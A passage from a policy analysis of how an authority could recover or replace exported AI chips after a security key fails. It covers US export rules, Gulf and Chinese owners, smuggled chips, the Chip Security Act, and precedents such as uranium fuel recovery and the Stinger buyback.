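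According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. That is about 760 H100s or 300 B200s, so the rule covers fairly small operations.

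Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". An authority could copy this for a failed key by setting a deadline for owners to surrender their chips and refusing new ones to those who missed it.

The rule also applies when someone resells a chip or starts using it for a restricted purpose, even if they had no part in the original sale. But it generally requires an event of this kind, so an owner who left a compromised chip in the same rack, doing the same work, might never trigger it. An authority that wanted the chip back would do better to make surrender a condition of the original licence, before the chip left the country.

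Another part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. It largely exempts companies headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting. Those companies' foreign sites are the easiest to deal with, since the parent company can order a swap and an American court can fine the parent for refusing. The host country could still object if the site ran public services, or if local law prevented inspectors from seeing customers' equipment.

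### Allied and Gulf owners

Companies in allied countries that want the next generation of chips have good reason to cooperate. Their governments may share the American worry about uncontrolled AI and could order the replacement themselves, as Britain did with Huawei equipment. Local inspectors and fines would then back the order, which would solve most of the enforcement problem.

Many of these governments paid for their own computing power so that they would depend less on foreign decisions. Having to give it up because an American company lost a key would confirm their fear of that dependence. They would probably ask for new chips before giving up the old ones, a say in how the new key was kept, and evidence that the old key had really failed. These requests are reasonable, but the evidence could be awkward to provide if it came from an intelligence agency.

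The Gulf states have less choice. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s each if they met security and reporting requirements. At $43,000 a chip, each allowance is worth about $1.5 billion, and both companies plan to buy far more. They are state-backed, easy to find and dependent on licences, so they resemble the owner in the top row of the table. They could turn to Chinese suppliers if relations worsened, but they would have to compete with Chinese customers for a limited supply.

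### China and the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed to meet US export limits and sell in China. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology was ready. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors or kill switches. The regulator has not published proof that they do.

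Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any they had installed. China was therefore willing to order chips replaced, at least in unfinished, state-funded projects.

The American position also changed in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Nvidia had received licences by early 2026, but Epoch found that it had not begun shipping by the end of January. The November 2026 rule has since made it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad.

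After all this, many Chinese officials would see a request from Washington to hand over H20s as proof that they had been right. Owners who agreed might also get into trouble at home, because 2021 rules let China's commerce ministry forbid companies to comply with foreign laws it thinks reach too far.

A trade-in would be unattractive even without political obstacles. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's peak 8-bit performance, and an exchange based on computing power would give the owner one B200 for 17 H20s. Those 17 chips have about 1,630 gigabytes of memory, compared with 192 in the B200, and much of the H20's usefulness for running models comes from its memory. Current export rules would block the exchange anyway. That leaves cash, which Congress seems very unlikely to vote to send to Chinese technology companies.

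China has one strong reason to want compromised chips gone. Whoever stole the root key could try to install altered firmware on them, and the Chinese government would not want a foreign intelligence service inside its data centres. It might order its companies to retire the chips or keep them away from sensitive work. If it was willing to destroy them, inspectors from a country both sides trusted could watch, so neither government would have to hand anything to the other.

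### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are the hardest to recover because holders would have to admit they broke the rules to get them, and the authority may not know whom to ask. Epoch finds that most of the smuggling appears to run through companies that assemble servers and through smaller cloud companies in Asia. In a 2026 US case, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending at least $500 million, and possibly as much as $2.5 billion, worth of Nvidia servers to China.

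*Tracking AI Chips*, a paper from Georgetown University's CSET, assesses location verification as a way to find out where exported chips have gone. The method would be most useful before a key failed. Afterwards, the holder of a smuggled chip in Shenzhen might be able to copy its identity to a machine in an approved country, which would answer the location check on time and with a valid signature. An authority would then have to rely on old location records and physical inspections.

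The government could offer an amnesty and pay cash for chips without asking questions. That might bring in some chips, but a smuggler could spend the money on newer ones. Paying more than the black-market price would also make smuggling more profitable, unless the scheme had a cut-off date. Paying informants may work better. A reward of $5,000 a chip for information leading to a seizure would add less than a seventh to the price of a replacement B200, and the money would go to someone other than the smuggler.

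### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the main proposal in Congress for tracking exported chips. In November 2026, senators were considering adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. The other two were the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026), which are also meant to keep AI chips, or the equipment for making them, from China.

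The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The full House passed its defence bill by 219 to 206 on 22 July, as MeriTalk reported, while the Senate's version had stalled. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), but the bill was not yet law.

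That support improves its chances but does not guarantee passage. A year earlier, the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers ahead of foreign ones, as part of the defence bill. Negotiators were expected to drop the act, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025).

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

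The version that Huizenga offered in June 2026 would require the Commerce Department, within a year, to mandate a security mechanism on advanced chips going to or moving within foreign countries. The mechanism could be a software location check, a periodic inspection, or a signed statement from a reliable company that all the chips are accounted for. The version includes little about what happens if the mechanism fails. If it could no longer confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden countries, the department's rules "may" require someone to report this, after a reasonable time for repairs.

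Even the duty to report was weaker by June. The committee's March text, which Rehman quotes, would have made it a compulsory part of the rules. Neither text orders a replacement, and the June text does not set aside money for one or assign the cost to the chipmaker, the exporter or the owner.

The June version would also leave most chips already abroad unaffected. Any stronger mechanisms the department later required would apply when a chip was exported or transferred, so a chip that wasn't moved or transferred would keep its existing mechanism. The bill doesn't cover chips in the United States. It also doesn't direct the department to require kill switches, or location checks that need hardware changes.

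The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the bill's federal cost at $12 million from 2026 to 2031, mostly for the equivalent of ten full-time staff. The same sum would buy 324 B200s. The estimate excludes exporters' costs for fitting the security mechanisms the bill would require, because exporters already need a licence to sell the chips and a new licence condition is not a "mandate" under the budget rules. CBO could exclude the cost of replacing compromised chips for the same reason if Congress made replacement a licence condition.

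The power to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user is the most useful part for a later replacement. An authority could use the record to begin a recall with a list of addresses. The record is optional, but Rehman argues that it should be compulsory.

The findings in the original text of Office of Representative Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) also suggest that secure chips could lead to larger and faster shipments to partner countries. A government that received more chips because their controls worked would stand to lose that benefit if the controls failed. It would also have agreed to those terms before anyone asked for the chips back.

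### Reactor fuel, refrigerants and missiles

The closest precedent for a chip trade-in is the American effort to recover highly enriched uranium, which many research reactors abroad used as fuel and which can also go into a bomb. The United States had supplied much of it. From 1978 American scientists developed less enriched fuel so that the reactors could keep running, and in 1996 the government began a programme to take back spent fuel from 41 countries. Rich countries paid a fee, while the United States covered the cost for poorer ones.

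Through this and related programmes, the United States has removed or confirmed the disposal of more than 7,000 kilograms of weapons-usable material, and more than 30 countries have given up all their highly enriched uranium. Part of the US leverage came from supplying fuel. A 1992 law allowed exports of highly enriched fuel only to reactors that agreed to switch when a suitable replacement existed. Germany avoided that condition for its FRM II reactor, which started up in 2004, by using highly enriched uranium from Russia.

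Some owners wanted something other than fuel. Serbia gave up 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 2002 after the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private foundation, promised $5 million to help clean up other waste at the site. Belarus agreed in 2010 to give up its stock but suspended the deal the next year when the United States imposed new sanctions over human rights. South Africa has kept about 220 kilograms from its dismantled bombs despite American requests. These owners based their decisions on politics and status, and a better price might not have changed them.

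The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that didn't join. Developing countries that joined got ten extra years to comply and, from 1991, money from a fund paid for by richer countries. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the treaty, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it originally targeted.

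The fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million. It pays only the "incremental cost", the extra expense of switching, which for chips would be the cost of buying early. If poorer countries held 100,000 of the reference fleet's chips, replacing them all would cost $3.7 billion, but on the earlier estimates the incremental cost of buying two years early would be $0.6 billion to $2.5 billion.

Even this treaty had a large breach. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan and found that the region's emissions of a banned gas had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year. Emissions fell after the discovery became public. A hidden data centre releases nothing so distinctive. Its heat and power use might reveal that it exists, but not which key is in its chips.

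The CIA's attempt to buy back Stinger missiles is a better guide to smuggled chips. The agency had supplied 2,000 to 2,500 of the shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles to Afghans fighting the Soviet army. In the early 1990s it began buying them back because it feared terrorists would use them on airliners, and Congress provided about $65 million. Steve Coll's history *Ghost Wars* (2004) puts the going price at $80,000 to $150,000 each, far more than a Stinger had cost new.

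At those prices the budget would cover 430 to 810 missiles. According to Coll, about 600 were still missing in 1996, and Iran had acquired around 100. Many commanders were willing to sell, partly because Stingers were of limited use in the civil war they were then fighting, where aircraft had little role. A smuggled B200, by contrast, can earn its holder money every day. The CIA also had no reliable count of how many missiles the fighters had fired, and it couldn't pressure them by withholding supplies because it had already stopped supplying them.

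### What replacing the rest would be worth

An authority should therefore expect good cooperation from US companies and most allied owners, and little from the holders of smuggled chips. The chips not handed over would matter disproportionately. Suppose the five large US companies hold 300,000 chips of the reference fleet, other owners within reach hold 175,000, and the remaining 25,000 are smuggled. The chance that a chip does forbidden work is an assumption here, but it is surely higher for the smuggled ones.

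| Owners | Chips | Chance of misuse | Chips misused | Replacement cost per misuse prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five large US companies | 300,000 | 1% | 3,000 | $3.7 million |
| Other owners within reach | 175,000 | 4% | 7,000 | $925,000 |
| Holders of smuggled chips | 25,000 | 40% | 10,000 | $92,500 |

Replacing every chip within reach would take 95% of the money and prevent half of the misuse, with the rest continuing on the 25,000 chips that nobody handed over. On these numbers the authority might do better to monitor the large US companies, replace the chips of owners it trusts less, and spend some of the savings on investigators.

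That conclusion depends on the compromised chips staying where they are. Once the controls fail, a chip may be worth more to someone who wants to evade them than to its present owner. If a quarter of the 175,000 chips leaked onto the black market and the chance of misuse there was also 40%, the number misused from the whole group would rise from 7,000 to about 22,750. Replacing the whole group would then cost about $285,000 per misuse prevented, less than a third of the figure in the table. If owners elsewhere refuse to hand over their chips, replacing these can become more urgent, because those owners are the likely buyers.

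The missing chips would matter most under a treaty that limits large training runs. The 25,000 smuggled B200s have the computing power of about 63,000 H100s. A government that suspected a rival of gathering them in one place might not keep to the treaty, no matter how many chips its own companies had shredded. It would want to know where the missing chips were before it paid to replace the others.
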